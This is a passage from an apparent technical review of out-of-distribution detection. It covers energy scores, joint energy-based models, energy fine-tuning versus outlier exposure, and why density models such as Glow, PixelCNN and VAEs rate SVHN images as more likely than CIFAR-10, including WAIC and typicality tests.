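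The updates to the different classes' weights in the last layer also cancel, so under plain gradient descent the average of these weights changes only through weight decay, the routine shrinking of all weights during training. Weights usually start small, so the average logit probably stays small in many networks. If so, pairs such as (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5), which differ only in their average logit, should be rare. Most of the energy score's advantage over MSP would then come from the second term, which is large when the classifier assigns extremely small probabilities to the classes it rejects. MSP barely changes when a rejected class's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

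Energy can also fail far from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that when an input x is scaled up to αx, every logit of a ReLU network eventually becomes a straight-line function of α. If any of those lines slopes upwards, the energy falls without limit as α grows, and the input scores as increasingly in-distribution. If they all slope downwards, the energy rises and the input correctly scores as OOD, so only in these directions does energy avoid the overconfidence of the softmax, whose MSP approaches 1.

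Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training brings the implied density closer to the real one by accident. They noticed that the gradients of a classifier's logits often highlight meaningful parts of an image, although the loss allows them to be arbitrary. Training networks to match the data's density more closely made the gradients more structured, and reducing the match made them less structured. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how gradients look, not OOD detection. The closer match also cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%.

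### Feature length and missing directions

The logits are computed from the feature vector z, so the energy depends on both the length and direction of z. If the bias terms are small, doubling z roughly doubles every logit. When the logits (10, 2, 1) become (20, 4, 2), the energy falls from about −10 to −20, while MSP only rises from 0.9995 to almost 1. Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, as Pearce and colleagues described, so energy can help separate them from familiar images even when MSP is close to 1 for both.

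Training methods can change this relationship. LogitNorm normalizes the logits during training to reduce overconfidence. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that LogitNorm causes two kinds of collapse in the features, and proposes a modified version to prevent them. So an energy score may behave differently on two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy.

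Some changes to the features do not affect the energy. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in which z can move without changing any logit. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) identifies these directions as a vulnerability of energy-based detection, since an unfamiliar image can differ from the training data along them and have the same energy. *CORE* (2026) makes the same criticism of every score based on logits, including MSP, the maximum logit and ODIN, which all miss OOD images that produce confident logits.

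*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) addresses a different problem: some classes receive larger logits than others on average. The method subtracts each class's average logit, measured on held-out ID images, before computing the energy. This centred energy averaged 81.27% AUROC across four ImageNet networks, compared with 81.82% for ordinary energy, so centring did not help on its own. The paper uses it as one of three components in a larger detector.

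Centring also cannot remove an unwanted c(x), because it subtracts the same list of numbers for every image, while c(x) varies between images. In the same tests, ordinary energy beat MSP on two convolutional networks but lost to it on two transformers, with an AUROC of 70.7% against MSP's 79.8% on one of the transformers. This variation is unsurprising because the training loss does not fix the energy's level.

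### Training the energy as a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already used the same formula before Liu and colleagues, but they trained it as a density. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) is an ordinary classifier network with an additional training goal. It maximizes

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is the usual classification objective. The second term makes the training images likely under the density implied by the energy, which fixes the overall level of each image's logits up to a constant shared by all images.

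Nobody can compute log p(x) directly because it includes Z, but its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ has a useful form:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here x is a real training image and x' is an image drawn from the model's density. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones. Ordinary classifier training has no such mechanism for raising energy away from the data.

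To generate x', Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise or an earlier generated image, then repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the energy and adds a little noise. They took 20 of these steps per training update, which is too few to produce true samples from the density, so the gradient is only approximate.

JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide-ResNet. Most of the loss came from removing batch normalization, a common training aid, which by itself raised the error rate from 4.2% to 6.4%. Training also regularly diverged, and the team had to restart it with different settings. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) traces this instability to poor generated images, which unbalance the two parts of the gradient, and proposes a way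 to rebalance them. Researchers still use JEMs. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, studies them as classifiers that also model their inputs.

The results for CIFAR-10 do not show that training energy as a density improves OOD detection. We would expect an improvement if energy detects OOD images because it approximates a density.

| Network | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
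|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | Steepness of the log-density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM | MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Standard classifier (Grathwohl and colleagues) | MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Standard classifier (Liu and colleagues) | Energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's likelihood ranks images in exactly the same order as its energy. JEM's softmax confidence detected OOD images better than its likelihood on all three OOD sets, and a score based on how steeply the log-density changes around an image also did better. JEM's likelihood tended to be higher for in-distribution images than for SVHN images, whereas the likelihood from Glow, a normalizing flow, had an AUROC of only 0.05 on SVHN.

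The last row uses the same formula as JEM's likelihood, but on a classifier not trained as a density model, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.91, compared with 0.67 for JEM. The networks differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. JEM may also have learned a poor density, which is hard to check when Z is unknown. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that energy works on ordinary classifiers because it estimates the density of images well. A simpler explanation is that the energy score measures how strongly an image shows the features the classifier uses to recognize its classes.

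### Energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure

Liu and colleagues also proposed training the energy directly for detection, using examples of OOD images. This builds on outlier exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual task while also training it to give every class the same probability on a large auxiliary set of other images. MSP should then be low on unfamiliar inputs.

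Energy fine-tuning leaves the softmax probabilities of the auxiliary images alone and raises their energy instead. It adds two penalties, called squared hinge losses, to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

An ID image has a penalty only if its energy is above m_in, and an auxiliary image has one only if its energy is below m_out. The penalty is the squared difference between the image's energy and that margin. For CIFAR-10, the best values were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, so an ID image with an energy of −11 would have a penalty of 12² = 144, and an auxiliary image with an energy of −7 would have a penalty of 2² = 4.

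These values come from Appendix B of the paper. The main text lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in, and values from −15 to −27 for m_out, so the two lists are evidently swapped. With m_in at −5 and m_out at −23, both kinds of image could have an energy of −10 without any penalty, and the loss would create no gap between them.

Liu and colleagues took their auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned the WideResNet for ten passes through the data, which took about six minutes on one GPU. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure and 33.01% for energy without fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it was 47.55%, compared with 58.10% for outlier exposure. More than half of the CIFAR-100 improvement over outlier exposure came from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 65.91% to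 28.97%. Classification accuracy barely changed. These results come from a single fine-tuning run, so they do not show how much the gap between the methods would vary with the random seed.

Fine-tuning uses OOD images, so the energy score is no longer unsupervised in either sense. Much of the improvement over MSP or ordinary energy may come from these extra images rather than the choice of score, so the fair comparison is with outlier exposure, which uses the same images.

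### What fine-tuning estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network would learn from this loss. Let p(i|x) be the probability that an image x came from the ID data and not from the auxiliary set. If the network sees x as an ID image with probability p(i|x) and as an auxiliary image otherwise, the energy that minimizes the average penalty is a weighted average of the two margins:

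$$E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-p(i|x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −23 and −5, an image that is certainly ID gets an energy of −23, one that is certainly auxiliary gets −5, and one that is equally likely to be either gets −14. The energy therefore ranks images in the same order as a two-way classifier between ID and auxiliary images would.

Classification does not determine the overall level of the logits. This undermines the density interpretation, and the proof relies on it too. The network can set the energy to whatever the hinge losses require without hurting classification, so fine-tuning turns that level into an additional output that separates ID from auxiliary images.

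By Bayes' rule, p(i|x), the probability that an image x is in-distribution (ID), rises with the ratio of the ID density to the auxiliary density. An ideally fine-tuned energy score therefore measures how much more likely an image is under the ID distribution than under the auxiliary one. It does not estimate the ID density alone, and fine-tuning with a different auxiliary set would give a different ranking of images.

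Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an exact ID density would rank images in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform random noise. They trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10. It detected the noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% on seven other OOD sets, slightly worse than guessing. Separating photographs from noise is so easy that a network learns little from it about how photographs differ from one another.

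Outlier exposure leads to a different score. For an ideal network, the probability of class y becomes

$$p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

where p(y|x, i) is the probability of the class if the image is ID. The result mixes two questions: whether the image is ID, and how clearly it belongs to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the drawback with one-euro coins, which have the same design on one side in every country and a national design on the other. Suppose a classifier must name the issuing country, and the auxiliary images show poker chips. It cannot identify the country from the common side, so an ideal network gives every country the same probability, exactly as it does for a poker chip. Outlier exposure cannot separate the two, but an ideally fine-tuned energy can, because the coin is clearly not a poker chip.

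In practice, mixing in the classifier's confidence often helped. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of OOD sets, using two auxiliary collections, 80 Million Tiny Images and OpenImages, a large set of photographs. They added OpenImages because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn their collection after other researchers found offensive images in it.

| ID set | Auxiliary set | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, energy fine-tuning |
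|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 8.27% | 9.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.20% | 18.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.89% | 32.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.03% | 35.91% |

Outlier exposure had the lower average FPR95 in three of the four comparisons, so they did not reproduce the clear advantage that Liu and colleagues reported for energy fine-tuning. The OpenImages comparison is slightly biased towards outlier exposure, because Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the outlier exposure networks for 100 passes through the data and fine-tuned the energy networks for only ten. The differences between methods were generally smaller than the difference between auxiliary sets on CIFAR-10.

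The choice of auxiliary set mattered most for near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, MSP on an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 89.6%. Energy fine-tuning with OpenImages reduced this to 76.9%, while outlier exposure gave 90.0%. With 80 Million Tiny Images, energy fine-tuning reached 93.8%. Both CIFAR sets were drawn from that collection, so its images closely resemble theirs. OpenImages photographs probably differ from CIFAR images in ways unrelated to class, and a network that relies on those differences will score CIFAR-100 images as ID.

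Wu and colleagues make auxiliary images from the ID data with simple transformations such as rotation, so they don't need an outside collection. They train the network to give the altered images a higher energy than the originals. The method relies on the assumption that real OOD inputs will lie beyond the altered images and so have high energies too.

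## When do density models rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their training data?

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs by estimating the density of the training data and flagging any input whose density is too low. His paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, tested the idea on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) notes that Bishop's density estimate used radial basis functions (smooth bumps centred on points in the input space) and that such methods typically do not scale to high-dimensional data. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues describe a test with 16 features per input, in which a model of four classes detected a fifth. They suspect that this success was a coincidence or depended on the small number of features.

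*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) recounts that Bishop also framed the task as a choice between an ID density and an OOD density. If the OOD density is the same everywhere, only the ID density affects the choice, so the right rule is to flag inputs with low ID density.

Deep generative models made it possible to estimate densities for whole images, but Bishop's rule failed on several standard pairs of image sets. In most of the known failures, the OOD images are visually simpler than the training images. Swapping the training and OOD sets usually removes the problem.

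### Three ways to compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model puts an image's colour values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN, a common example, assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities assigned to the values that occur. A value predicted with probability 1/2 lowers the log-likelihood by one bit, and a value predicted with probability 1/256 lowers it by eight.

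A normalizing flow uses an invertible function f to turn an image into a latent vector z = f(x) of the same length. Its log-likelihood has two terms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first is the log-density of the latent vector, usually under a standard Gaussian, so it is higher for vectors closer to the origin. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around the image. Stretching a small region spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so if f doubles the volume, the density at x is twice the density at z. In one dimension, f(x) = 2x turns a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 into a standard one. At zero, the latent density is 0.40 and the stretch is 2. Multiplying them gives 0.80, the original Gaussian's density at zero.

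Computing this determinant for 3,072 values would normally take a lot of computation. Flows avoid this with affine coupling layers, which split the values into two halves, a and b. Each layer leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b·exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are neural networks. The layer is easy to reverse because a is still available, and its contribution to the volume term is the sum of the outputs of s. Glow stacks many of these layers and mixes the colour channels between layers.

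A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image x from a shorter code z. Its exact likelihood requires an average over every possible code, so it uses a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image, and p(z) is the distribution of codes assumed in advance. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that grows as q(z|x) departs from p(z). The bound can be looser for some images than for others, which complicates comparisons between data sets, a problem that autoregressive models and flows do not have.

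### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST. They then measured the likelihood each model assigned to images from the same dataset and from a different dataset with images of the same size. Lower bits per dimension (BPD) means a higher likelihood.

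| Images | BPD, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | BPD, Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant colour (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The CIFAR-10 model assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to the animals and vehicles it was trained on. The gap of 1.075 BPD is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density roughly 10^994 times higher. For the Fashion-MNIST model, the gap was about 880 bits. Likelihoods for training and test images from the same dataset differed by less than 0.1 BPD, so overfitting does not explain these results. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few unusual images do not explain them either.

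Constant images had the highest likelihoods. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would therefore accept a plain grey square as a typical CIFAR-10 image. It would reject random noise, which took almost twice as many bits to encode with the CIFAR-10 model as to store as raw pixels.

Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than its training data when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by a much smaller margin. The failure was not symmetric, since Glow gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN when trained on SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST when trained on MNIST.

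### Ruling out simple causes

To check whether the problem was specific to Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both tests with a PixelCNN and a VAE. Both models also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to Fashion-MNIST. RealNVP, an earlier flow, behaved like Glow. The failure appears in all three model families, so the VAE's inexact likelihood bound cannot be the general cause.

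The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 hardly changed when the team averaged the likelihoods of five Glows trained from different random starts, so it is also unlikely that the gap came from a single model learning a poor density by chance. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the lower BPD throughout.

Splitting Glow's likelihood into its two terms seemed to show why it was higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed the difference. Nalisnick and colleagues already suspected the volume term because it rewards a flow for sensitivity to small changes in the input, which many other training methods penalize.

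They tested this by removing the scaling from the coupling layers, so that each layer only shifted values. The remaining operations stretch space by the same amount for every image, so only the latent density can affect the ranking in this constant-volume Glow. SVHN images still had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the failure doesn't require a volume term that varies between images. The team attributes the higher likelihood to SVHN's pixel values, which have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less.

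### WAIC and its conflicting results

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same failure independently. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of only 7.5% on SVHN, far worse than guessing. Unlike in the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN images mostly landed closer to the latent origin than CIFAR-10 images, which gave them a higher latent density. Two versions of Glow can therefore produce nearly the same wrong ranking through different terms of the likelihood.

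To fix the ranking, Choi and colleagues trained several models and penalized images on which they disagreed. Their score is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are taken over models with different weights θ. Suppose three models give one image log-likelihoods of −100, −101 and −102, and a second image −80, −90 and −100. The second image has a higher mean (−90 against −101) but also a higher variance (66.7 against 0.7). Subtracting the variance from the mean gives a WAIC of about −157 for the second image and −102 for the first, so the second looks less familiar.

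The result depends on the units. Dividing all the log-likelihoods in this example by ten would shrink the variances a hundredfold, and the second image would then score higher, at −9.7 against −10.1. Converting to BPD rescales log-likelihoods in the same way, so computing WAIC from BPD values could remove most of the variance penalty.

With five Glows, WAIC raised the AUROC for SVHN from 7.5% to 100%. The improvement presumably came from the variance penalty, since Nalisnick and colleagues gained nothing by averaging likelihoods. But Morningstar and colleagues got very different results when they tested WAIC, also with five models. In the table, the models are Glows for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for the other two training sets.

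| ID set | OOD set | Likelihood, Choi and colleagues | WAIC, Choi and colleagues | Likelihood, Morningstar and colleagues | WAIC, Morningstar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 7.5% | 100% | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.6% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 93.8% | 95.6% | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 42.3% | 76.6% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
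| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 56.8% | 79.6% | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The second team's AUROC was only 14.3% on SVHN, the case WAIC was supposed to fix. Choi and colleagues had been puzzled by their own success. In a test with simple Gaussian models, WAIC was highest at the centre of the distribution, just like the likelihood, so it should have accepted SVHN images whose latent vectors lay too close to the centre. They found that the distance of SVHN vectors from the origin varied more from model to model than that of CIFAR-10 vectors, which increased the penalty on SVHN images. That variation may depend on how the models are built and trained, so WAIC is not a dependable remedy.

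The two teams also disagree about Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Choi and colleagues found that their VAE's reconstructions of digits were barely recognizable. Yet the pixel errors, which made up most of the likelihood bound, were about as large as those for clothing. Retraining with the code penalty at a tenth of its usual weight encouraged better reconstruction and fixed the detector. Morningstar and colleagues also used VAEs with an adjustable penalty, which may explain their 93.1%.

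### Which pairs fail and which do not

The table below combines the results of the three teams for likelihood alone. "Less likely" is the outcome a detector needs.

| Trained on | OOD images rated more likely | About equally likely | OOD images rated less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, constant grey | CIFAR-100 | CelebA, ImageNet at 32 × 32, noise |
| CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | | Noise |
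| ImageNet | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (in most tests), constant black | | notMNIST, noise |
| SVHN | | | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA, ImageNet at 32 × 32, noise |
| MNIST | | | Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot, notMNIST, noise |

Reversing the score to flag high likelihoods would not solve the problem. It would catch SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model, but it would accept noise and most CelebA faces. Flagging low likelihoods can work almost perfectly when the datasets are swapped. In tests by Morningstar and colleagues, a Glow model trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.0%.

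Likelihood can also fail by barely distinguishing new classes when the images are otherwise similar. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 52.0%, close to guessing. The AUROC for detecting upside-down CIFAR-10 images was 50.5%.

Likelihood can also work on data other than images. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on legitimate credit card transactions, and it detected fraud with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

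### Later models and other data

Density models can rate unfamiliar images as likely even when their training data contains only one class. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained on a single Fashion-MNIST class, such as trousers, and MNIST digits still received high likelihoods. A flow or VAE usually has to map all its training classes to a single Gaussian, and giving each class a separate latent Gaussian did help. For a Glow trained on trousers and sneakers, this change raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits much less likely. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets of the training data, because using all the images would have required many more Gaussians.

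Recent papers still report this failure. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA give SVHN a higher likelihood, and that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the OOD images. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describes the problem as common in flows. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, find that continuous flows, which transform images gradually instead of in separate layers, map OOD images to very unusual latent vectors, but the likelihood does not capture what is unusual about them.

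Li and colleagues found that even a Diffusion Transformer, a recent kind of image generator, can fail badly at OOD detection. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to properties of raw pixels and report good results from modeling the features of a pre-trained network instead.

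Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in chemistry in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. They trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of proteins bound to small molecules, held out seven protein families as OOD sets, and added two test sets that were closer to the training data. The likelihoods ranked eight of the nine sets broadly as expected, but the model rated one family, the α-carbonic anhydrases, as more likely than its training data. These complexes are simpler than the others, with fewer atoms in the small molecule. The parallel with SVHN is not exact, because the complexes vary in size while the images in each benchmark pair have the same number of values.

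Outside the α-carbonic anhydrase family, data sets with lower likelihoods had larger errors in a separate model that predicts how strongly the molecules bind. The correlation between a data set's median log-likelihood and its average error was −0.88. A user who relied on low likelihood as a warning would still have missed the α-carbonic anhydrases entirely.

Graber and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding 18 measurements of the path each complex follows as the diffusion model turns it into noise, such as how far the path strays from a straight line. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 95.1% on the α-carbonic anhydrases. It compares a density fitted to ID complexes with one fitted to OOD complexes, so, unlike the likelihood alone, it needs examples of OOD data. It also did poorly on a group of transporter proteins, where its AUROC was 63.9%, compared with 91.9% for a standard anomaly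 detector applied to the binding model's features.

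## Why does a density model give high likelihood to unfamiliar images?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but *Resultant* (2024) still calls the failure unresolved. Researchers mainly disagree about whether low likelihood is the wrong sign of unfamiliarity, in which case even a perfect model of the ID data would fail, or whether the principle is sound and the trained models are at fault.

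### Lower variance

After reporting the failure in 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues looked for its cause in simple statistics of the pixels. They approximated the log-likelihood around a central image x₀ with a quadratic function. They then compared its average over OOD images, drawn from a distribution q, with its average over ID images, drawn from p*. If x₀ is the mean of both sets, the constant and linear terms cancel and leave

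$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀, and each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much the pixel values vary. Near a peak of the density, the curvature is negative, so the set of images that varies less has the higher average likelihood.

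For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature comes only from the Gaussian latent density. The formula then reduces to one term for each colour channel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and each α depends on the network's weights. The other numbers are the differences in variance between the two data sets. In the first channel, for example, CIFAR-10 has a variance of 61.9 and SVHN 49.6. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. This fits the finding that the gap hardly changed during training or when the team averaged five models.

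Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Two other results are consistent with this. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, which varies more than SVHN and both CIFAR sets, assigned all three higher likelihoods than its own data. The likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images also rose when the team greyed the images by moving every pixel value towards 128.

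A perfect model can fail in the same way. Suppose the ID data follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the model is exactly that distribution:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

The squared length of an ID input averages 3,072. If the OOD inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, theirs averages 768, so their log-likelihood is higher by an average of (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the gap is 0.54 BPD when divided across the 3,072 dimensions. The log-likelihoods of ID inputs have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every OOD input has a higher likelihood than every ID input, and the AUROC is close to zero.

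Even a simple Gaussian model can give unfamiliar images high likelihood, so the failure does not require a deep network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.02, which means SVHN images almost always received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

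Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the variance derivation crude. Its quadratic approximation is accurate only near x₀, the average image, and real images lie far from it. The calculation also ignores correlations between pixels, and its final form does not apply to an ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies between images. Kamoi and Kobayashi add that the approximation amounts to treating the whole model as one broad Gaussian. Images close to the centre of such a Gaussian can look nothing like the training data.

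### Typical sets

In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Their distance from it averages about √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The model gives the OOD inputs with variance 0.25 a high density but almost never generates anything like them, because probability is density multiplied by volume. These inputs lie at about half the usual distance from the origin. Halving the distance raises the log-density by 1,152 nats, but a ball with half the radius has only 1/2^3072 of the volume, which lowers the log-probability by 2,129 nats, for a net loss of 977 nats.

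Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that deep models behave the same way. Their Fashion-MNIST model never generated an all-black image, for example, although it rated that image as the most likely. They therefore suggested checking whether inputs lie in the model's typical set. Formally, this is the set of sequences of N inputs that satisfy

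$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - \mathbb{H}[p]\right| \leq \epsilon$$

where the entropy H[p] is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p, and ε is a small tolerance. For large enough N, a sequence drawn from p falls in this set with a probability above 1 − ε. For a single input from a high-dimensional Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell around the centre.

The typicality test applies this definition to a batch of M images:

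1. Estimate the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out ID data, and measure how far each batch's average lies from that estimate. Set the threshold at a distance that 99% of these batches do not exceed.
3. Flag a new batch if its average lies beyond the threshold in either direction.

The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. It flagged at most 5% of ID batches.

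| Model and ID set | OOD set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
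| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging over a batch makes even a small shift in likelihood visible, but it requires a group of images that are all ID or all OOD. It also fails when the two sets have the same average likelihood, as happened with the PixelCNN and notMNIST. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. The nearly equal likelihoods of the two sets are enough to explain this result. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute it to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have no classes in common.

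### Typicality for single images

A detector usually has to classify one image at a time. Wang and colleagues tested a single-image version, which flags an image if its likelihood is far above or below the ID median. With PixelCNN++ (a later version of PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69. On CelebA faces, which already had low likelihoods, it reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77.

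They also point out that the theory behind typical sets covers only certain kinds of distribution, and the distribution of natural images may not be one of them. Even for a Gaussian, typicality is a weak test. A vector of 3,072 numbers that repeats the same pair throughout can have exactly the typical length, although no real sample would look like that.

Their own test looks for such patterns by predicting each colour value from the earlier ones and checking whether the prediction errors are still correlated, which they should not be on ID images. The test reached an AUROC of 0.95 on SVHN using the same Gaussian whose likelihood scored 0.02. A model that ranks images poorly by likelihood may therefore still contain the information needed to detect OOD images. The result also shows how much SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in simple pixel statistics. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes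 unlike any in CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, the test's AUROC fell to 0.60.

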